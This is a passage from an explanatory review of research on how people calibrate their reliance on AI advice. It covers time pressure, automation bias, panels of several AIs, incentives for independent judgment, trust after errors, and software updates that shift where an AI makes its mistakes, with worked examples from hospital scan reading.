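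Henrique and Santos tested three such algorithms on records from three earlier experiments, not on live users. In one set of records, doctors had diagnosed growths in the bowel from videos. The results were reported in points, which convert to an accuracy of 85% for the doctors with an AI's help and 87% for the AI alone. A bandit built on a small neural network reached 96%, but one built on decision trees reached only 75%. On another set of records, the decision-tree bandit did best, so a hospital would have to test several versions on its own data.

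The 96% may also be too high. The records contain 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 growths, so the algorithm may have learned to recognise growths it had already received feedback on. It also received that feedback immediately, which is rare on a ward.

### Asking several AIs

A hospital could also show doctors the opinions of several AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. People answered alone, then saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on incomes (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not on reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Giving the AIs human names and faces made no difference to accuracy.

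Whether the AIs agreed mattered more. On questions about incomes, when all three AIs contradicted a person's first answer, people accepted 90% of right advice and 79% of wrong advice. When the AIs split two to one and the majority contradicted the person, these rates fell to 46% and 40%. The dissenting AI made people much less likely to follow the majority, but hardly any better at judging when to follow it. In panels of five, one dissenting AI reduced how often people switched their answers about reoffending from 67% to 38%. After a three-to-two split, people were no more accurate than they had been alone.

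Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the effect of unanimity partly to pressure to conform. Following unanimous panels was also partly sensible, because they were usually right. But agreement is strong evidence only if the AIs tend to make different mistakes, and a vendor could easily produce five versions of one model that nearly always agree.

### Rewarding independent judgment

Even someone who knows exactly how accurate an AI is may follow it too often, because checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a formula. Let $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ be the chances that the AI and the person would be right, $\gamma$ the reward for a right answer, $\beta$ the penalty for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ the cost of the person's effort. A rational person accepts the advice when

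$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the person deciding values the effort of solving the problem at a penny. The last term is then about 17 points, so someone who would be right 80% of the time does best to accept an AI that is right only 64% of the time. Higher stakes shrink this term if the person deciding feels them, for example through legal liability. A bonus for right answers that people reach independently also offsets the term, and a bonus of $\lambda / P_H$ offsets it exactly.

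In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. They saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could accept the answer or choose their own. One group received a flat bonus for any right answer they chose themselves, and another received a targeted bonus that applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

| Payment for a right answer | AI's answer accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | Images finished |
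|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept less advice, but their effects on accuracy are much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, yet they are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be indistinguishable from chance with 60 people in each group. The 7-point gain on images where people tend to beat the AI is more promising but also uncertain.

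The flat bonus encouraged some people to game the system by choosing to solve an image themselves and then giving the AI's answer. A few admitted they did it for the money. The rate of such answers was 45% with the flat bonus and 17% without a bonus, though some of the matches must have been honest agreement.

Hospitals rarely pay doctors by the scan, but a heavy workload similarly discourages them from checking the AI's advice. When a doctor has forty scans waiting, every minute she spends checking one delays the rest, so shortening her queue may do more for her independent judgment than telling her to be careful.

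### Choosing an arrangement

Chen and colleagues compared six additions to an AI's suggestion, with 18 people trying each. Showing confidence levels produced the clearest improvement in accuracy. Asking people to rate their own confidence and the AI's, or to consider reflective questions written by the AI, produced no significant gain. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone had also seen the AI's suggestion before the questions appeared, so they could no longer form an independent judgment.

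The times below are partly estimates, and several of the warning signs are untested suggestions.

| Arrangement | Added time | Error it reduces | Error it can increase | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment first | The time an unaided judgment takes | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | First answers are worse than those of colleagues without AI |
| Advice on request | A second or two | Accepting wrong advice | Missing right advice | Staff hardly ever ask |
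| Advice only after a disagreement | An unaided judgment, plus a second look at disputed cases | Both, in disputed cases | Mistakes that person and AI share | Audits find many errors on which staff and AI agreed |
| Fixed wait | 10 to 30 seconds | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Staff do something else, then accept as soon as the wait ends |
| Explanations that adapt to trust | 10 to 15 seconds when they appear, plus a rating after each case | Over-reliance at high trust, under-reliance at low trust | The opposite error, if the trust was deserved | Staff decide the same way with or without them |
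| Bandit indicator | A glance | Both, on old records | Either, if the algorithm suits the data badly | Following it does worse than always following the AI |
| Panel of AIs | Perhaps 15 seconds for each extra opinion | Rejecting right advice, if the panel is unanimous | Accepting wrong advice, if the panel is unanimous | Staff accept the panel's unanimous errors |
| Targeted bonus | About a second per image | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | "Independent" answers match the AI's unusually often |

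The best choice depends on which error does more harm. The doctor reading head scans could record her own reading first and then apply the threshold rule set out earlier to any disagreement. That doesn't catch a bleed that she and the AI both miss, so the hospital still needs someone else to check some of the scans they agree are clear.

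## Using advice against the clock

A doctor who reads a scan herself and then compares her reading with the AI's is in effect checking the AI, and how well she checks depends on how much time she has. When she is rushed, she catches fewer of the AI's errors and overrules more of its correct answers. If she is rushed enough, she would do better to accept the AI's answer without checking it.

### When a check is worth making

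Suppose the AI errs in a share $q$ of cases. A check corrects a share $d$ of its errors and wrongly overturns a share $f$ of its right answers. Compared with accepting every answer, checking changes the share of right decisions by

$$qd - (1-q)f$$

In an invented example, an AI errs in 5% of cases, and an unhurried check corrects 80% of its errors but overturns 1% of its right answers. In 100 cases, the check corrects four errors and creates about one, a net gain of about three right decisions. If haste lowers the share of errors corrected to 50% and raises the share of right answers overturned to 3%, the check corrects 2.5 errors and creates 2.85, a net loss of about a third of a decision. The rise from 1% to 3% accounts for much of this decline because the AI gives nineteen right answers for every error.

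Setting the gain to zero gives the error rate at which a check breaks even:

$$q^* = \frac{f}{d+f}$$

This is 1.2% for the unhurried check and 5.7% for the hurried one, so the same AI is worth checking only when there is time to spare. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target may be making the hurried kind. Hurried checks become harder to justify as AIs become more accurate.

Time spent on one patient is taken from another. If each check means that $c$ right decisions are lost elsewhere, on average, the break-even rate rises to $(f+c)/(d+f)$. If one right decision is lost per hundred checks, the break-even rate is 2.5% for the unhurried check and 7.5% for the hurried one.

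The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed bleed is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, whether a hurried check is worthwhile depends on what the AI reported. Suppose it reports 100 scans as clear and is wrong about five. The hurried check prevents 2.5 missed bleeds and raises 2.85 false alarms, which is well worth it. If the AI instead flags 100 bleeds and is wrong about five, the same check removes 2.5 false alarms but creates 2.85 missed bleeds, which does far more harm than good. A hurried check of flagged bleeds would be worthwhile only if more than about 35% of the flags were false. Some real alarms are that unreliable; in the Copenhagen trial, 82% of the alerts were false. So a doctor who can check only some of the AI's readings should generally start with the all-clears. This comparison makes those checks look somewhat better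 than they are, because looking for a missed bleed means searching the whole scan.

A warning on doubtful cases can make hurried checks worthwhile. Suppose a warning appears on ten of the 100 cases in the first example, and those ten contain three of the AI's five errors. Hurried checks on those ten alone add 1.3 right decisions, whereas hurried checks on all 100 lost a third of one. Since the doctor now makes a tenth as many checks, she may also have time to do them properly. If she does, the gain rises to 2.3, three quarters of what she would get from checking all 100 properly.

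A hospital can measure $d$ and $f$ by testing staff and AI together on old cases, but values from an unhurried test would make checking look better than it is under time pressure.

### How haste changes the use of advice

Haste may worsen anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, so people who are short of time may stop sooner and end up closer to the anchor. If they see the AI's answer first, it can become the anchor even if it is wrong.

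The best evidence from professionals comes from an experiment with the 28 pathology experts mentioned earlier, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with a real AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment, and *Stuck on Suggestions* analyses it further. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper on confirmation bias, has matching figures that evidently come from the same data, so the three papers count as one piece of evidence.

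The researchers measured how much weight an expert gave the AI. If $I$ is the expert's own estimate, $A$ the AI's and $F$ the final one, then

$$\text{weight} = \frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

The weight an expert gives the AI's advice is the fraction of the gap they move from their own first estimate toward the AI's. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% gives it a weight of 0.5. The experts relied on the AI more under the countdown, with the average weight rising from 0.48 without it to 0.54 with it, but their confidence in their answers barely changed (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5).

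The measure does not distinguish moves toward the AI's estimate from moves away from it, so an expert who moves away also gets a positive weight, as does one who simply gives a different answer two weeks later. If time pressure makes estimates more erratic, the weight could rise without any anchoring. In a regression that accounts for direction, the AI's estimate also had more influence under the countdown (a coefficient of 0.48, against 0.41 without it), which makes this explanation less likely.

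Giving the AI's estimate more weight did not lead to more cases of automation bias. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. By this standard, wrong advice changed a right estimate to a wrong one 38 times in 560, 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The final estimates in these cases were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 percentage points, against 19.4), and the researchers conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. But with 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance.

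Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's help. A time limit made it harder to move away from the AI's prediction, though people with relevant knowledge managed better. The paper also cites a study of shoppers' price judgments in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

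Haste also shortens the search for evidence. Someone searching a suitcase for a weapon can stop after finding one, but has to look everywhere before declaring the suitcase safe. A deadline should therefore do the most harm to judgments that nothing is there.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tested this with 45 novices, who had 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in an X-ray image. They could see only the part of the image inside a small window that they moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it they had uncovered. In half of the trials, an automated aid had already indicated whether there was a threat.

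People with 5 seconds uncovered less of the safe bags before deciding than people with 10 seconds, and they were right less often (83.7% of the time, compared with 90.4%). Most of the extra errors were missed weapons, though some of these may reflect the scoring, which counted late answers as "no weapon". The short limit also made people depend on habit. Most of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, and people with 5 seconds were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was there than when it was elsewhere. With 10 seconds, the location made no difference.

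The aid also shortened searches of safe bags, whatever the time limit. This is worrying when an AI tells a doctor that a scan is clear. If she has two minutes, she may look only where bleeds usually occur. If there is a bleed in an unusual place, the AI may well have missed it too.

### Sensible deference or missed errors

Relying more on an AI under a deadline can be sensible, because haste makes people less accurate but leaves the AI's accuracy unchanged, so following the AI is more often the better choice. But people can also rely on it more because they fail to notice when it is wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the sensible response changes how often people follow the AI, while failing to notice its errors increases their discrimination loss.

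*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) provides good evidence for the sensible response. In the study, 129 people saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They gave an answer, saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. The unaided figures below follow from the averages in the paper.

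| Viewing time | Right alone | Right with the aid | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers about 20% more often with 2 seconds than with 10. But their first answers were also wrong about 15% more often, and having more wrong answers to change can explain most of the extra changes. Hua and colleagues offer the same explanation.

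The shorter time limits did not significantly increase how often people accepted the aid's errors. When the aid was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The larger drops at 2 and 5 seconds may reflect haste, but the aid made only two errors at each time limit, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. An earlier experiment by the same team found no significant effects of time pressure at all, despite a large sample. The researchers suspect the faces in that experiment were too easy to match, so the aid could add little.

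People also lost more accuracy by rejecting the aid's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. The aid alone would have scored 92.3%, but people using it averaged 78.9%. To score that low, they must have rejected more than 14% of its right answers, even if they corrected none of its errors. Someone with 2 seconds to look at two strangers' faces would have done much better by accepting every answer the aid gave.

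People switched to the aid's answer more often when they doubted their own. When they were guessing, they switched in 30% of the cases where the aid was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they felt sure, they switched in 6.7% of cases, whether the aid was right or wrong. These percentages are rough because they include cases where people already agreed with the aid, but they suggest that people knew when they needed help but not whether the aid's answer was right.

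The luggage experiment also fits the sensible reading. Its aid was right 85% of the time, slightly less often than people working without it (88.3%), and people did not depend on it more under the shorter time limit. Rieger and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies by Rice and colleagues, in which the limits were tighter, the aids were more reliable, and dependence increased.

The response is harder to call sensible in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Participants solved logic puzzles in which they played doctors choosing medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, a passable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Under time pressure, participants saw a timer count down from a recommended 60 seconds for each patient, but they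 could go over it.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without the timer. People without AI worked much faster with the timer (41 seconds per puzzle, against 63) but were just as accurate, so time pressure gave people no more reason to rely on the AI. Over-reliance on advice that people saw before answering rose from 51% to 56% with the timer, which could be due to chance. People who had worked with the timer also kept hurrying after it was removed, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare.

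The second experiment therefore gave each of its 316 participants only one condition. This time the timer significantly increased over-reliance on advice shown first. Under the timer, participants who saw the advice first were also faster than those who made their own judgment first, with similar accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing advice first offers the better trade-off between speed and accuracy under time pressure, although people accept more of the AI's errors.

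Some of this over-reliance may have been reasonable. The researchers counted accepting a passable medicine as over-reliance, though it earned half a point and was easy to verify. Someone trying to treat as many patients as possible might well accept it and move on to the next patient.

In both experiments, people who over-relied on the AI more in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half too. An instructor could perhaps use a few practice cases to spot new doctors who accept whatever the AI suggests. These cases should be timed, because in the first experiment, people's behaviour in an untimed first block did not predict what they did later.

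*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reports an experiment in which 302 online workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half of the AI's advice was wrong, so relying on it more could not have helped. Accuracy fell in a condition where workers earned a bonus for a right answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. Workers in that condition who saw explanations also accepted less of the right advice and more of the wrong advice, but the statistical analysis linked time pressure only to accuracy, so the changes in reliance may be due to chance. The workers did not know how often the AI was wrong, and one said that in the timed cases they just went with its answer.

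These workers took about 20 seconds per review under the time limit and about 30 without it, though the limit would have let them keep nearly to their normal pace. When wrong answers carried a fine, people took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer over the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Most people can barely tell these reviews apart, so extra thought may have had little chance to help.

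Haste can also make people follow an AI less. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestions when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time allowed for the first look depended on the task. Perhaps people who have already answered keep their answer when they have only a moment left, because reconsidering takes time. A deadline may therefore make people rely more on advice they see first and less on advice that arrives late.

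The sensible response of deferring more when rushed seems to explain most of the extra reliance in the face-matching experiment, and the puzzles suggest that people also let more errors through. But even a doctor who is right to defer more often when rushed will pass on more of the AI's errors and be less likely to notice them.

### Ten minutes, half an hour, an hour

With longer deadlines, people can choose when to consult the AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to decide whether a city should accept a company's offer to settle a dispute over contaminated water. Participants justified their decision in an essay based on seven documents, some untrustworthy or irrelevant. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and a chatbot that had the documents was available at different times. The table gives average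 essay scores, which mainly reflect the number of valid arguments and references to the documents.

| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. Late access may have been a distraction, since 38% of the people who got the chatbot late said they couldn't use it effectively. With 30 minutes, people who got it late did better than those who had it from the start. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes were not, so the claim that early access does harm when there is plenty of time is tentative.

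People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes also remembered less of the documents than people without it, and judged the documents' trustworthiness correctly 34% of the time, compared with 44% for those without it. This matters for calibration because a person who has not weighed the sources is less able to notice when an AI has relied on a bad one. The experiment did not test that directly, since the researchers planted no errors and, in their own tests, found none in how the chatbot used the documents. The scores also do not measure whether people made a good decision.

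A commander with ten minutes and a pile of reports should therefore probably consult the AI at once, while one with half an hour should probably read the reports first. The cutoff will depend on the size of the pile. In a trial run without a deadline, people took about 20 minutes to do the task, so 10 minutes was about half the normal time.

In an experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues, developers who had one hour handed more of their work to AI than those who had four. They also reused its output more directly and went back and forth with it less. Across both groups, developers who handed over more tended to understand their own code less well, apart from a few who used the AI to learn about an unfamiliar task. The researchers did not measure how often developers accepted wrong code, so the study shows that a shorter deadline increases delegation, but not whether it increases error.

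### Where rapid calibration breaks down

A signal of uncertainty doesn't help someone who has no time to read it. The hotel-review experiment gives a hint of this. Written explanations helped people accept right advice and resist wrong advice when there was no deadline, but the benefit disappeared when they had 30 seconds per review. The explanations were generic text that a chatbot could have written for either answer, and the differences were small, so this is weak evidence about good explanations. But even a good explanation takes time to read, and people who hurry more than they need to will skip it even when they have time to read it.

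Reflection is just as easy to skip. In the first puzzle experiment, people working against the timer took an average of 56 seconds when they had to answer before seeing the advice, and 39 seconds when the advice came first. A tight limit may not allow the extra 17 seconds, and a doctor who has to record a first answer can enter anything just to see the AI's. Telling staff how long they really have may help a little, since the hotel-review workers needlessly left a third of their time unused.

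Sometimes the evidence is gone by the time the advice arrives. In the face-matching experiment, the photographs disappeared before people saw the system's answer, so they could only check it against memory, whereas a passport officer can still look at the traveller. A dispatcher has the same problem as the participants if an alert appears after the caller has stopped describing the patient's breathing. More time to decide would help little in such cases, but another look at the evidence might. Systems for urgent work should therefore keep the image on the screen beside the advice, or let the user replay the last few seconds of a call or video.

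Unfamiliar cases make it harder to decide whether to check the AI's advice. The AI's error rate on them is unknown and probably higher than usual, which is a reason to check. But the person is also less likely to correct an error, because she may not know the right answer either. Haste makes this worse by directing her attention to the usual places, as it did with the luggage screeners, and emergencies tend to combine unusual cases with short deadlines. Even with a correct warning, a doctor can't make a calibrated choice if she can't read the scan herself in the time left.

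### What fits in the time available

People with only seconds to decide can't work out how far to trust an AI, so someone has to decide most of that in advance. For example, a hospital can choose the threshold for action and which cases need a check, and a doctor can learn one or two of the AI's failure patterns before her shift. Then she only has to recognise the pattern or warning and take the agreed action. If she has a few minutes, she can also examine the case herself.

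| Method | Seconds | Minutes | An hour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure patterns learned beforehand | Yes, if they are visible at a glance | Yes | Yes | Partly tested. People who had taken lessons judged road images in about 6 seconds, but without a deadline. |
| Threshold for action set beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inference from the arithmetic |
| Warning with an agreed action | Probably | Yes | Yes | Inference |
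| Confidence figure | Perhaps, beside a marked threshold | Yes | Yes | Inference from tests without a deadline |
| Mark on the suspicious spot | Perhaps, for one spot | Yes | Yes | Inference |
| Written reasoning | No | Only if short | Yes | Weak. Its benefit disappeared at 30 seconds per review. |
| Judgment first | Only if an unaided judgment takes seconds | Yes, if both steps fit | Yes | Tested with faces seen for 2 to 10 seconds and puzzles with a 60-second timer |
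| Reading the documents before asking a language model | No | Not with 10 minutes for a 20-minute task | Probably | Tested at 10 and 30 minutes, with uncertain differences |
| Checking an outside source or asking a colleague | No | Perhaps one | Yes | Inference |

The entries for time limits of seconds are the least certain, because the experiments with such short limits used faces, luggage and tissue images, and only the tissue images were judged by professionals.

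Suppose the doctor on her first night has two minutes for a scan, and the hospital has found that few of the AI's flags are false. If the AI flags a bleed, she should act on it and not spend the two minutes looking for reasons to disagree. If it reports a clear scan with no warning, she should check the places where this AI is known to miss bleeds. If it reports a clear scan with a warning, she should disregard the all-clear and spend the two minutes reading the scan herself, or ring the radiologist at once if she knows she can't read it in that time.

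## Keeping trust current after errors, updates and changed conditions

The doctor's plan for her two minutes relies on what the hospital has learned about its AI, such as where it tends to miss bleeds. That knowledge applies to one version of the software and the patients it was tested on. A new version may miss bleeds elsewhere, and a new scanner may produce images that the AI reads less well. The doctor's trust can also change when it shouldn't, for example after one memorable error.

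### How far one error should move trust

In experiments on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues had people watch an algorithm, a human forecaster, both or neither predict outcomes such as how well MBA students would do. People then chose whose forecasts to rely on, and those who had seen the algorithm err were much less likely to choose it.

Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how much:

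$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{S p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

$p_0$ is the person's earlier estimate of the AI's accuracy, $S$ is how many cases that estimate counts as, and $c$ and $f$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen since. If a doctor's estimate is 95% and counts as 100 cases, one error should lower it to about 94.1%, while one right answer should raise it to only 95.05%. If it counts as only ten cases, one error should lower it to about 86%, so newcomers have good reason to react more strongly.

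An error should therefore move her estimate 19 times as far as a right answer. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that failures changed trust more than successes did among 75 people using an automated aid in a memory test, but that alone does not show that people overreact.

After learning whether an AI was right, people often don't change their estimate of its chance of being right in future. Biswas and colleagues analysed 7,200 such occasions and found that the estimate stayed the same on 67.3% of them. On average, people adjusted their estimates by about half as much as they should have under the formula, but when they made any change, it was nearly the full amount. Some estimates may have stayed the same because of rounding, since the right adjustment is often less than a point.

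Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how the number of errors and the difficulty of the failed tasks affect later use. They showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

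The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the success rates people had seen, a chance to use the tool was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so they undervalued the good tool much more than the bad one. They may have doubted their own ability to instruct the tool, or disliked the gamble. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only a cent or two more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The errors gradually reduced use but did not make people abandon the tool.

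Organisations can try to repair trust after an error. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up to the 2015 experiments, reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and that telling people algorithms can learn reduces this aversion. Neither method shows people whether the AI still deserves their trust, and the second would mislead staff whose software doesn't learn between updates. It is better to put the error in context: "That was its fifth error in the last 100 scans, which is what we expect."

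### When outcomes contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians notice that an AI is wrong when they can see the evidence. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

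| | Drug works: 70% recover with it, 20% without | Drug useless: 70% recover either way |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 out of 100 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. To detect this, a physician had to compare only the patients who had received the drug. In the second experiment, recovery rates were the same with and without the drug, yet physicians thought it worked, and worked better in the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive.

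Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested. The task was also much simpler than real medicine. But the problem in the first experiment also exists in real hospitals. If doctors order follow-up scans mainly for patients the AI has flagged, they will find few of the bleeds it missed, and its all-clears will look more accurate than they are.

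### Rare errors and less checking

As an AI improves, its users see fewer errors and check less, which human-factors researchers call complacency. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 193 people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. People with the more reliable aid made better and faster decisions overall, but were more likely to accept its bad advice. Showing how the aid had calculated its scores stopped people with the less reliable aid from rejecting too much good advice. It did not stop people with the more reliable aid from accepting bad advice, perhaps because they weren't checking closely enough to benefit.

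Checking less can be sensible, since a hurried check of a very accurate AI may do more harm than good. But people who check less also see fewer of the errors that would show they need to check more. Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases, and staff check every case and catch 80% of its errors, so they see four errors per 100 cases. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and staff now check only a quarter of cases, they see one error in 500. The error rate they see has fallen to a twentieth of its old level, while the true rate has fallen only to a fifth. If the AI then deteriorates to 5% again, they will see one error per 100 cases and may still think it is 99% accurate.

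People can underuse a good aid as well as become complacent with it. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people and found that they used an aid less efficiently as it became more useful. It links such shortfalls to a tendency to underuse aids.

### Updates that move the errors

Updating an AI to a more accurate version can make its users less accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions for elderly patients. The developer then releases an update that raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the doctor doesn't know that the new version makes errors on elderly patients.

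Here is an invented example with 1,000 scans, of which 600 are sharp and 400 blurred. The doctor has learned that the AI errs mainly on blurred scans, so she checks those, catches 80% of the errors and accepts the rest of the AI's readings unchecked. (The example ignores right answers that she wrongly overturns.)

| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
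| AI's accuracy | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| AI's errors on sharp scans | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| AI's errors on blurred scans | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Scans she checks | Blurred | Blurred | Sharp |
| Errors left after her checks | 14 | 26 | 10 |

The update nearly doubles the errors that get past her. If someone tells her to check the sharp scans instead, fewer errors get past her than before the update, though she has to check 600 scans rather than 400.

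Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, that could be as high as 930 of 950, or 98%. An update with a high score can still be harmful, because the score treats all new errors alike and the ones that matter most are in cases that users have stopped checking. The paper's stricter definition calls an update compatible with a particular user if the new version is right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it.

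The researchers tested updates in the assembly-line game with the AI called Marvin. After 75 of 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Players earned more if the update added no new kinds of error. If it added new kinds, they earned less than players whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to relearn when Marvin made mistakes.

Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during retraining for errors on cases the old version got right. In tests on medical, criminal-justice and credit data, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Without the penalty, compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. These figures are probably lower than they would be for a routine update, because the researchers trained the old models on only 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000.

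Users often don't know what an update has changed. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss cases where even experts can't say why a new version gives a different output for the same input. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Many smaller changes don't require one, but they can still affect when users should trust the system. Telling users about every change would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing only those that cross a threshold of practical importance. They also note that copies of the same system can behave differently at different sites, so what a doctor learned about the product at one hospital may be wrong at another.

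Announcing an update is not enough to keep trust current. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and another in which a notice that merely announced an update helped restore trust after failures. Such a notice could restore trust in a system that still has the fault.

### Noticing a slow decline

An AI can also get worse while its software stays the same, because the patients, the scanners or the way staff use them have changed. Engineers call this drift. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed how 240 students tracked the accuracy of a ship-classification aid when that accuracy could change without warning. The students' estimates lagged behind the changes and never fully caught up. The most recent result also strongly influenced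 their estimates.

Many of the students' estimates fitted a simple rule. After each case, the estimate $r$ moves part of the way towards the latest result $a$, which is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(a - r_{\text{old}})$$

The model that did best overall usually updates slowly under this rule (with $\alpha$ around 0.03), but switches to a fast rate (often around 0.35) when recent results look very different from the long-run record. One error lowers an estimate of 95% to 92% at the slow rate. At the fast rate, the estimate drops to 62%, and a few right answers then restore most of the loss. A person who updates this way can overreact to single errors and still miss a lasting decline in accuracy. When the aid's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% for 40 cases, a model with no learning best described nearly half of the students whose behaviour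 clearly fitted one model.

People are better at noticing a decline in an aid's accuracy when watching for one is part of their job. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people checked an aid's reports of scratches on phone screens and pressed a button if they thought it had become less accurate. When the aid started at 90% accuracy, half of them would report a drop of about 4.6 percentage points within 100 cases. For half to report it within 20 cases, the drop would have to be nearly 16 points, an estimate extrapolated beyond the largest drop tested.

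According to the fitted curve, a typical participant had about a 55% chance of reporting a real five-point fall within 100 cases, and a 9% chance of reporting one that had not happened. Someone who just counted errors and reported a fall at the fifteenth would do about as well (54% and 7%). So the main limit in this experiment seems to have been the amount of evidence, not people's ability to use it. But the participants checked every output, which few busy doctors do.

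### Telling people about a change

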